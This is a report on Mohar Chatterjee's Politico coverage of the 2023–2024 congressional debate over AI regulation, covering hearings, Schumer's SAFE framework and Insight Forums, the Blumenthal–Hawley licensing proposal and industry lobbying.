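# Mohar Chatterjee's Politico reporting on Congress and artificial intelligence, 2023–2024

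## Chatterjee's job at Politico and how Congress handles AI bills

Mohar Chatterjee reported on artificial intelligence policy for Politico, a news organisation that covers government and politics, from June 2022 to October 2025. Her congressional stories of 2023 and 2024 cover the debate in the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, over what federal law should require of AI companies. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. No single committee was responsible for AI, and no general statute covered it. Members held hearings, invited company leaders to the Capitol and introduced dozens of bills.

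### Career and beat

Chatterjee earned two bachelor's degrees at the California Institute of Technology, one in mechanical engineering and one in business economics and management. She completed a dual master's in journalism and computer science at Columbia University in May 2022 and started at Politico the next month.

Chatterjee's CV gives one title for her whole time at Politico, artificial intelligence and special projects reporter, but she began as a fellow. Talking Biz News, which follows hiring in business journalism, announced that Politico had picked her to cover technology and AI after a year in the fellowship. The notice is undated, but a year from June 2022 puts the appointment around the middle of 2023. If that is right, she wrote any spring 2023 stories near the end of her fellowship and that autumn's coverage as a staff reporter on the beat.

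On her CV, Chatterjee highlights an investigation of how Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency prompted technologists to leave the Pentagon, a magazine feature and audio investigation on AI clones of living psychologists, and a feature and podcast on Eastern European cybercrime during the war in Ukraine. None of these is about Congress, and the Pentagon investigation dates from 2025 or later, because Musk's department began work that year. Her congressional reporting has to be traced through the credit lines on individual stories.

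### Three formats, different readers

Anyone can read Politico's ordinary news stories on its website. Digital Future Daily is a free newsletter that began in the spring of 2022. In a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, Sudeep Reddy, then Politico's global managing editor, said it was about "the next wave of technology". Steve Heuser, whom Reddy announced in the memo as Politico's first global technology editor, edited it at the start. The newsletter runs interviews and long discussions of single ideas, so readers can easily mistake an interviewee's argument for the writer's.

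Morning Tech is a trade newsletter from Politico Pro, the subscription service Politico launched in 2011. According to MediaPost's *'Politico' Takes Daily Newsletters Weekly For Some Readers*, plans started in the high four figures, and Politico intended to move readers without a Pro subscription from the daily Morning Tech to a weekly edition. Politico Pro advertises its reporting as tailored for government affairs professionals, in practice lobbyists, company policy teams, trade associations and the officials who deal with them. These readers want to know details such as when a subcommittee meets and who has a copy of the testimony. In a job advert preserved in Talking Biz News' *Politico seeks tech reporter to write newsletter*, Politico called Morning Tech the centrepiece of its technology policy coverage and said its writer would also file daily and breaking news. The same reporting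 can therefore appear in both the newsletter and a story, under different credits.

### What a credit line establishes

When Chatterjee has the sole byline on a story, she is responsible for the reporting and the wording, although editors cut and reorder copy and usually write the headline. A joint byline shows that she and a colleague shared the work, but not who interviewed whom, who wrote the opening or whose idea the story was. A contributor credit, which Politico gives in a "with help from" line, shows only that she supplied some material, not what it was.

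In the Morning Tech issue for 6 February 2024, *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation*, for example, Mallory Culhane (2024) credits help from John Hendel, Alfred Ng and Mohar Chatterjee, but no individual item is signed. Hendel covered telecommunications and Ng covered privacy, so Hendel may have written the item on broadband subsidies and Ng the one on a location-data lawsuit, which would leave the AI items for Chatterjee. That is a reasonable guess, but Culhane may have written every AI item herself and taken a single detail from Chatterjee. Chatterjee is also one of twelve staff members listed at the foot of the issue as accepting tips, which shows only that she belonged to the team.

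Culhane credited other colleagues with specific stories. For example, she named Andrew Atterbury when she summarised his story on a Florida social media bill. She credited no item to Chatterjee in this way, so no sentence in the issue can safely be treated as Chatterjee's writing.

Chatterjee's choice of sources and her emphasis can be studied in the stories that carry her byline. A reader can count how many of the people she quotes work for AI companies, or check whether a lawmaker's claim about China gets a reply. It is much harder to infer her opinions from such a count, because editors assign stories, the committee calendar determines the subjects, and the people who return calls before the deadline get quoted. Culhane's issue went out at 5:45 in the morning, hours before the hearing it led with, and she based that item largely on prepared remarks she already had from a subcommittee chairman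 and a university dean. She may have featured them more because she had their remarks early than because of anyone's view of research funding. A pattern across many stories under Chatterjee's sole byline would be stronger evidence of her opinions, especially if rival reporters at the same events had chosen differently. Even then, the arguments she attributes to a senator would show what the senator argued, not what she thinks.

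### From a hearing to a law

Culhane's issue is also a useful guide to the stages of lawmaking, because a hearing, a framework and a bill all appear within a few paragraphs.

At a hearing, a committee questions witnesses, usually in public, to build a record and often to let members state their positions. Members do not vote on legislation there, and the hearing itself changes no rules. On that February morning, two House Science subcommittees met jointly to discuss AI in scientific research while another House panel discussed AI and the First Amendment.

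A framework is a statement of what its author thinks a law should contain. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had presented one at a conference the day before. It had no legislative text, so the Senate could not have voted on it, and nobody had to obey it. Several of the best-known AI proposals of 2023 were also frameworks, though they are easily mistaken for bills. Hickenlooper's Senate website has a copy of the Morning Tech newsletter, printed the next morning, which is a small sign of how closely Capitol Hill offices follow it.

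A bill has text, a number and a sponsor. The CREATE AI Act, for example, was H.R. 5077 in the House, and its backers wanted to fund a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. A single member can introduce a bill, but it becomes law only if both chambers pass identical text and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. A bill that has not become law when a Congress ends expires, and a sponsor who still wants it must reintroduce it in the next Congress. A new programme also needs funding, which Congress normally provides in a separate law from the one authorising the programme.

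Few AI bills become law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, the legislature's nonpartisan research staff, Laurie Harris (2023) reported that a search for AI and related terms found 235 bills in the 117th Congress (2021 to 2023). Of these, 75 focused on AI or had a provision about it, and six became law. For the 118th Congress, up to late June 2023, the search found 94 bills, of which 40 focused on AI or had a provision about it, and none had become law. Eighteen of those 40 duplicated other bills wholly or in their AI provisions, as happens when allies in the House and Senate file the same proposal.

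AI measures that become law are often part of larger bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of bills using the term "artificial intelligence" that members had introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 of which had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were AI provisions in spending bills or in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. A measure has a better chance of becoming law if its sponsor can get it into that act than if it needs a separate vote.

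### The majority leader and the committee chairs

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was Senate majority leader throughout the 118th Congress. By long-standing precedent, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first when several senators want to speak, and leaders have used that priority to control which bills reach the floor and when. This control is more useful for stopping bills than for passing them, because ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 of the 100 senators. Schumer's caucus had 51, so he needed nine Republicans even if his whole caucus supported a bill. The bill then needed a majority in the Republican-controlled House.

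Most bills never get as far as the leader's decision. They first go to committee, under jurisdiction rules that assign them by subject. The Senate usually sends a bill to the one committee with the strongest claim to it, while the Speaker of the House can send a bill to several. The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a hearing and, more importantly, whether to hold a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda.

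AI fits this arrangement badly. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles consumer protection and technical standards, Judiciary handles copyright, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles federal agencies' use of software, and other committees cover elections, the workplace and defence. A broad AI bill touches most of these areas, so each committee's chair has a reason to want a say. Narrow bills are easier to assign to a committee, particularly when the sponsor chairs it. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was promoting a bill against deceptive AI in elections on the day of Culhane's newsletter, chaired the committee responsible for federal elections.

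A Senate majority leader can bypass a committee chair by using a Senate rule to put a bill on the calendar without committee action, or try to attach its text to a must-pass bill. Either move antagonises colleagues whose cooperation he needs on other business. Schumer's AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings with invited speakers in the autumn of 2023, were outside the committee system, so senators could learn and bargain there but could not send a bill to the floor.

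### Federal AI measures before 2023

Congress had been passing AI laws for some years before ChatGPT, mostly about the government's own research and use of the technology. It first defined artificial intelligence in statute in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Harris judges the largest of the laws that followed to be the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as a division of the defence act for fiscal year 2021.

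That act gave a statutory basis to the American AI Initiative, which President Trump had started by executive order in 2019. It created an office and an interagency committee to coordinate federal AI work, and an advisory committee. It also required the National Science Foundation to support a network of AI research institutes, ordered a study of AI's effect on the American workforce, and set up a task force to plan the computing resource that the CREATE AI Act's backers later tried to fund. Companies selling chatbots might join the new research programmes or lobby the new officials, but the act set no requirements for how they built or tested their products.

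Before the debate of 2023, Congress also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance on managing AI risks. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, just over three weeks into the 118th Congress. Its core consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank applying them to a lending model would decide who is responsible for it (govern), work out whom the model affects and how it might fail (map), test for those failures (measure), and then fix, restrict or abandon the model (manage). Governing continues throughout, while the other functions apply to particular systems at particular stages.

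The framework is voluntary. A bank that skips the testing breaks no rule, and NIST does not inspect anyone's compliance. NIST's framework is a working manual for organisations, while Hickenlooper's was an outline for legislators. NIST issued a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the original framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

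Other measures from before 2023 dealt mainly with federal agencies. The AI in Government Act of 2020 set up a centre to help agencies adopt AI and required the White House budget office to issue guidance on its use, including on discrimination and bias. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2023, required most agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided for AI research and work on technical standards.

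The executive branch had gone a little further towards overseeing AI in private industry, but only in guidance documents. In November 2020 the budget office sent agencies ten principles for overseeing AI outside government and asked them for plans. Nearly three years later, Harris found few comprehensive public replies. In October 2022 the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that creates no rights enforceable in court.

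Some members of Congress had wanted to impose binding duties on companies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to make certain firms assess the effects of automated systems used in important decisions, but Congress did not pass it. When the 118th Congress opened, general laws against fraud and discrimination applied to AI products, but no federal statute written for AI required a developer to obtain a licence, run a safety test or notify the government before releasing a model.

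## Spring and summer 2023: many proposals and no agreed purpose

By early May 2023, members of Congress had proposed at least half a dozen plans for artificial intelligence, on problems ranging from nuclear command to automated lending. Politico surveyed the plans that week in "'It's got everyone's attention': Inside Congress's struggle to rein in AI". The copy in circulation has no byline and Chatterjee's authorship is unconfirmed, so this report attributes the story to Politico rather than to her. She has the sole byline on a Politico story about Sam Altman's Senate testimony later that month, and on a July interview with a researcher who thought Washington was treating old problems as new.

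### What lawmakers proposed

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, wanted a national commission on AI. That January he had introduced a resolution on safe and ethical AI that ChatGPT wrote (Spectrum News, *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI*, 2023). He introduced a bill to create the commission on 20 June with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. The commission would review the existing approach to regulation, recommend any new office the government needed and develop a risk-based framework (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*, 2023). Its 20 members would deliver an interim report after six months, with proposals for urgent regulation (MediaPost, *Bipartisan Bill Would Establish Commission To Explore AI Regulation*).

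Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a task force with a narrower job. *Bennet Introduces Legislation to Stand Up An AI Task Force* (2023), published by his office, describes a top-to-bottom review of AI policies across the federal government. His office's one-page summary of the bill, *Assuring Safe, Secure, and Ethical Systems for AI (ASSESS AI) Act* (2024), argues that the White House blueprint and NIST's risk framework had not given agencies a specific enough roadmap. The bill concerned the government's own use of AI and would not have applied to a company selling a chatbot to the public.

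The nuclear-launch bill, which Lieu sponsored in the House, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The New England Council's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Pending Before the 118th Congress* (2023) lists it as H.R. 2894.

Other plans would have applied to private companies. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, favoured disclosure rules, which allow a product to stay on the market but require someone to disclose the AI in it. The House privacy bill, left over from the previous Congress, went further. It would have required companies to evaluate an algorithm's design and inputs for potential harms before using it, if they had built it to process personal data for a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan. Because the duty depended on the type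 of decision, it would have covered older scoring software as well as chatbots.

Schumer's plan was the broadest and the least finished. In April, Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence* described his proposal to make companies let independent experts test AI systems before a public release or update, and let users see the results. He sorted the rest into four guardrails called Who, Where, How and Protect. The first three covered information about who trained a system and for whom, where its data came from, and how it reached its answers. Protect meant aligning systems with American values, but Schumer did not say how to measure that.

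The sponsors of these plans were worried about different things, so although the plans were compatible and could all have passed, a senator who supported one had no particular reason to spend time on another. In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, a catalogue she compiled at George Washington University, Lenhart (2023) saw the major shift of those months in how members framed the subject, as they began to talk of "near-term risks" and "existential risks". Requiring checks on lending software would do little about existential risks, nor would licensing the most powerful models be much help to someone whom a bank's software had wrongly turned down.

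### Study first or early action

Lieu wanted Congress to study AI before regulating it, because he thought members did not yet know enough to write good rules. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was also wary of moving too fast. She told Politico that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favoured regulation but had not named any rules he wanted.

Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat whom Schumer had recruited to the Senate AI working group, wanted early action. Schumer explained the reason most fully in June, when he warned that AI would have "evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted in its usual way. Many members were also thinking of social media, an industry Congress had left alone while it was small and then found very hard to regulate once it was large.

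The two camps disagreed about which mistake would be harder to undo. A badly drafted law stays in force until both chambers agree to change it, which can take years, while a late law faces opposition from companies that have already built products and hired lobbyists around having no rules. Lieu's bill, the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), tried to avoid the choice by stating that Congress did not intend the commission to preclude other legislation. Even so, a pending report gives reluctant members a respectable reason to wait. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the bill the day Lieu introduced it (CCIA, 2023). Buck complained that Congress was moving "too slow", as Elkind (2023) reported for Fox News in *GOP Rep. Ken Buck warns Congress is 'behind' on AI*. However, the bill Buck was promoting would have produced reports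 before any rules.

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, could hold up either route. The Senate sent Bennet's task force bill, the *Assuring Safe, Secure, Ethical, and Stable Systems for AI Act* (2023), to her committee, and broad rules for companies would probably have gone there too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the House privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but Cantwell thought its enforcement provisions too weak and never took it up.

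Software companies were asking for rules. Many sell to other businesses, and a bank or hospital is more likely to buy a system if the law sets out what its maker must check. A single federal statute is also cheaper to follow than a different one in each state. For more than three years, IBM had called for regulation based on risk, and Ryan Hagemann of its policy lab said the stakes were "too high for Congress not to act", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023).

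The companies also had the money to lobby for their positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) cites an OpenSecrets analysis in which 123 companies, universities and trade associations spent $94 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2023. That total covers all their lobbying, including on AI, so they spent less, perhaps much less, on AI alone.

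### China, Europe and the six-month pause

Lawmakers and lobbyists used China to argue for opposite policies. Schumer announced his April plan in the same week that Beijing published its own draft rules for AI. He called the Chinese rules a "wake-up call" and argued that if the United States did not regulate, China would write the rules other countries followed. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that Schumer's plan was a response to the Chinese rules.

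Opponents of regulation feared that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Neil Chilson, a researcher at the libertarian-leaning philanthropic network Stand Together, worried that a mistaken law would "cede ground to China". He was speaking to Chatterjee's colleague Derek Robertson, who wrote the 18 May issue of Digital Future Daily, *The one big problem Washington faces on AI* (2023). Schumer and Chilson could both be partly right, because a country can lead in building AI and still have little influence over other countries' laws. The argument against regulation depends on how much a given American rule would slow an American company, and neither man offered evidence of that.

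The European Union was then close to adopting its AI Act, a single law that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Supporters of regulation could cite it as proof that a legislature could act, but Roll Call (2023) reported in September that many people in Washington thought the Europeans were being too hasty. In The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence*, Heinrich called the European law a poor model for anyone who needed 60 senators. In the same article, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, suggested that Congress begin with smaller pieces.

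Hardly anyone in Congress wanted AI development to stop. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, dismissed the idea in Politico's May story. Members who saw AI as a race with China were unlikely to accept a pause that bound only American companies. Warner was also cautious about ambitious legislation. "If we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs," he said on a Politico podcast. The R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) used the remark to argue for narrow, incremental bills.

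### Sam Altman before the Senate

Altman testified on 16 May to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The night before, a bipartisan group of House members hosted him for dinner. By July he had met at least 100 lawmakers, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Chatterjee has the sole byline on Politico's story about the hearing, *AI hearing leaves Washington with 3 big questions*. She organised three hours of testimony around questions senators had left unsettled: whether AI needed a new federal agency, who owned the data used to train it, and how far it would affect the 2024 election. She wrote that a larger doubt was "whether Congress has any stomach for regulating a new industry at all".

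She thought the agency might have support in both parties, and called that surprising. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, hoped for an agency but pointed out that an American one could do little about AI built abroad. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, backed an agency that would license powerful new AI tools. Altman supported both ideas, and told reporters afterwards that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, was a precedent for international oversight.

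Altman offered an answer to Lofgren's complaint when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked him for specific rules. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. Independent experts would audit companies against those standards.

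He did not say where the threshold should be, though the scheme's reach depended on it. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Robertson that Altman had asked for licences only for highly sophisticated autonomous agents or AI able to design a new pathogen. On that reading, the licensing rule would not have covered OpenAI's products at the time. Licensing appeared again in September in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and Altman has continued to ask for oversight. Semafor reported that in June 2026 he was on Capitol Hill promoting a federal blueprint that included mandatory review of models.

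Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. Chatterjee reported her as saying that existing oversight was enough and that more would stifle innovation, and called this a "more familiar industry talking point". IBM was asking Congress for rules on high-risk uses of AI, to be enforced by existing regulators, but readers could conclude from the report that it wanted no new law. IBM and OpenAI disagreed about who should regulate AI and what they should regulate, and the short news story reduced this to a disagreement about whether to regulate.

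Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pressed Altman about the use of copyrighted work as training data. In Chatterjee's account, he had little to offer angry artists and writers beyond saying that people should be able to opt out. Chatterjee and her colleague Rebecca Kern reported on a House hearing about copyright and generative AI the following day. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, feared that campaigns would use AI to target undecided voters, and Amy Klobuchar worried that ChatGPT would give people wrong information about voting. Altman agreed with them, and called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade "one of my areas of greatest concerns".

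### Rumman Chowdhury's objection

Senators at the hearing kept citing social media as the mistake they did not want to repeat. Two days later, Robertson suggested in a newsletter that the comparison could mislead, because lawmakers were applying vocabulary from old privacy debates to a new technology. In July, Chatterjee interviewed someone with nearly the opposite complaint.

On 7 July, Digital Future Daily published *5 questions for Rumman Chowdhury* (Chatterjee, 2023), an edited interview. Chowdhury had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and was helping to organise a public exercise in which hackers would look for flaws in AI models. "Very few of these problems are new problems," she said. She was surprised and frustrated that people were having conversations from years earlier as though for the first time.

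Chowdhury wanted money and legal protection for outsiders who find faults in AI systems, because companies had threatened lawsuits to silence independent security researchers. In her written evidence to the House Science Committee that summer, *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing* (2023), she explained that the Justice Department had promised not to prosecute good-faith researchers under the federal anti-hacking law, but companies could still sue them, and state laws were often vaguer than the federal one. She asked Congress to extend the existing protections to AI explicitly. She also said that "brakes help you drive faster" in response to the claim that regulation slows innovation.

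Chowdhury was less reliable on the technology. She told Chatterjee that large language models were "way overhyped" and compared the excitement with a craze for chatbots in 2017, a view that badly underrated what the models would soon do. Her point about old problems does not depend on that forecast. A lender's failure to explain a refusal is the same problem however new its software is, and Congress already had a bill that dealt with it. She also thought new institutions were needed, and her testimony recommended a federal office for responsible technology and a global body for AI. Chatterjee covered the hacking exercise in August, in *Hackers in Vegas take on AI* (2023).

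### The SAFE Innovation Framework

By then Schumer had replaced his April plan with the SAFE Innovation Framework, which was not a bill. He presented it on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Brendan Bordelon covered it for Politico. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer called innovation the "north star" and set four other goals. Security meant keeping AI from hostile states and criminals and protecting workers from losing their jobs to it. Accountability covered exploitation, racial bias in hiring, and payment for artists and inventors. Foundations meant democracy, especially elections. Explainability meant that users could find out why a system gave one answer and not another.

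In April, Schumer said he would require companies to submit to independent testing before a release. In his June speech, he spoke of guardrails for how companies develop and audit AI but did not repeat that requirement, the largest change from the April plan. He also replaced several of the earlier commitments with questions, and asked, for example, whether the government needed to intervene at all to encourage innovation.

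Schumer was firmest about explainability. He wanted to require companies to build systems that explain their answers in simple terms, and he had made his other goals depend on this. But researchers had not solved the problem, and Schumer said that even experts do not always know why the algorithms produce the answers they do. A model can easily generate a plausible explanation of its answer, but nobody could guarantee that the explanation was true.

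Schumer also proposed a new process. He argued that hearings, with five minutes of questions for each member, were too slow, so he planned to hold AI Insight Forums in the autumn on ten subjects, from copyright to "guarding against doomsday scenarios". Jalonick (2023) observed in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*, an Associated Press report, that Senate leaders usually leave such work to individual senators or committees, and that House Republican leaders had set out no ambitious goals.

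Critics faulted the framework for different reasons. The free-market R Street Institute, in *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*, saw it as a move towards "permission slip regulation", in which companies would need official approval before innovating. Schumer's speech contained no licensing proposal, so the charge was a stretch, but it was a fair worry about where the process might lead. A Tech Policy Press article, *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics* (2023), credited Schumer with a serious and systematic approach but urged him to begin with more basic measures.

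Axios (2023) reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation. Schumer said he had asked them the week before to look for Republican partners, and he named Cantwell first. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on her committee, told a Politico technology summit that "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area," in remarks that Gulf News carried.

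## Autumn 2023: the Senate's AI forums and the split over licensing

On 13 September 2023, Politico published "Senate starts to fracture over how to govern AI" by Mohar Chatterjee and Brendan Bordelon. The Benton Institute (2023), which compiles a daily digest of communications policy news, linked to it the next day. The article is the only Politico story on Congress from September to December 2023 with a confirmed Chatterjee byline. Its text was unavailable, so the account of the dispute below comes from other reporters and official records.

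When Schumer opened his AI Insight Forums with a closed meeting of company leaders and their critics, senators disagreed about both what to do and how to decide it. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted the government to license advanced AI and had held a public hearing on the idea the afternoon before. Schumer had not committed to any particular rule.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley led the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May. They had released their framework by 7 September, the date of the law firm Akin's client note, *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The framework was a short outline with no legislative text.

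The first proposal was licensing. In the copy published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The senators gave GPT-4 as their example of a general-purpose model, so OpenAI's main product would have needed a licence, although it would not have needed one under Samuel Hammond's reading of Altman's own proposal.

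The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences and would share enforcement with other agencies and perhaps with state attorneys general. It would also monitor AI's effect on employment. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff because they feared the industry would capture it.

They proposed letting both the oversight body and injured people sue AI companies. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also ban some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.

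The transparency provisions would make developers disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Companies would have to watermark deepfakes, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious failures. The framework also covered everyday harms. Under a separate heading on consumers and children, a company using AI for an important decision would have to tell the person affected and offer a human review, which could help a borrower wrongly turned down by a bank's software.

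Under the framework, Congress would also use export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights. The Biden administration had already restricted sales of some high-performance chips to China in October 2022, and the framework would have extended limits to models.

### The hearing on 12 September

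Seven senators attended the subcommittee's hearing, and Blumenthal told them he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), shows that much of the licensing scheme remained undecided.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing, calling it "indispensable" for some high-risk uses but not enough for every problem. He also wanted agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to learn to assess AI in their own fields. His model was aviation, where Boeing cannot sell a new airliner for passenger use until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. He thought the developer of some future "GPT-12" could face a similar check before release.

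Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether a statute would require a company to have a licence to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it in a product, and how powerful the model would have to be for the requirement to apply. Smith thought the licence should mostly cover deployment, meaning the model's release for use. He admitted that the threshold was hard to set. He said a small open-source model might do only four things well, but one of them could be helping someone create a virus.

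William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, favored basing the rules on how a model is used, with strict rules for one that chooses medical procedures and few for one that controls a building's temperature. He doubted that any government could control the creation of models, because the parameters of even a very large model fit on a big USB drive and developers could train models abroad. Ossoff saw the same difficulty with rules on deployment, since someone could load a trained model onto a device that was not online.

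Hawley and Blumenthal answered Ossoff two years later, with a bill introduced in September 2025. It would require federal evaluation of any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used in training, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A developer that released such a model without taking part in the evaluation would owe $1 million for every day it stayed in use. This threshold is easy to write into law, but it would miss Smith's example of a small model that could help make a virus.

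Two other people at the hearing disagreed with the licensing plan for opposite reasons. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that companies turn audits and certifications into box-checking. He praised the framework's many tools but wanted Congress to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. John Kennedy, who had asked Altman for specific rules in May, thought senators were "not nearly ready" to write a good bill. He expected "baby steps" and was promoting a bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would make companies label AI-generated content.

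The senators' plan for export limits also met resistance. Dally argued that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI. He said that customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, programmers would write their software for those, and the United States would lose its lead. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Smith was more willing to give up sales that would help someone abuse other people's rights, but he resisted when Hawley urged Microsoft to leave China, even though the country accounted for only 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue.

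### Inside the first forum

Schumer invited the guests and hosted the forums with the other three members of the Senate AI working group, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The Associated Press reported that each guest at the first meeting had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, and that Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). An afternoon session covered questions such as licensing (Axios, 2023).

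Gabby Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), published by Tech Policy Press, is the fullest public record of the series. Miller counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators at the first forum, where the senators could listen but not ask questions. Far fewer senators had attended Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing, but each could question a Microsoft executive in public.

About 60 per cent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Chatterjee had interviewed in July, also took part, as did civil rights and labour leaders. Musk and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, talked about existential risks, and Zuckerberg talked about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed licensing. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley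 researcher and the only academic invited, tried to direct attention to harms already occurring.

Schumer asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up. He presented this as a consensus, but the question covered everything from a labelling rule to a new agency, so Krishna could raise his hand alongside people who wanted the licensing he opposed. Schumer acknowledged in Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) that guests had mentioned licensing and testing but "no consensus emerged yet". He said one of the biggest questions still to answer was whether to create an agency.

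Schumer had reason to go slowly. He needed Republican votes, and Young, one of the two Republicans helping him, had joined partly to make sure Congress did not act "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". Blumenthal called his own work complementary to Schumer's, but he and Hawley proposed a rule and invited objections, while Schumer sought agreement before proposing one.

### Republicans on licensing

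The dispute over licensing crossed party lines. Republican Lindsey Graham and Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren had written a bill to create a digital regulator with licensing powers. Hawley told Communications Daily that licensing could be "sensible" if it made companies' operations visible (*Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans*, 2023).

Marco Rubio of Florida, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, objected that Washington would have no control over companies using AI in China or India, so licensing could put American firms at a disadvantage. This argument is strongest for sales abroad, because Congress could also require licences for foreign models offered in the United States. Rubio was also unimpressed by company leaders' support for regulation, because "they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators." Smith had also warned at the hearing against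 a licence so demanding that only a few large companies could get one.

Ted Cruz distrusted existing regulators. That Monday he had written to the Federal Trade Commission to raise concerns about its plans to regulate AI for disinformation and bias, according to The Washington Times (2023). His position later shifted, at least on the most serious risks. Semafor reported that by September 2026 he was working with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, now the majority leader, on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

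### The argument over closed doors

Hawley stayed away from the first forum and called it a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Warren attended and complained about the format. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023), published in Fortune, quotes her as saying, "All of the senators are sitting there, and ask no questions." Graham compared the forum to tackling alcohol problems by meeting beer distributors. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public.

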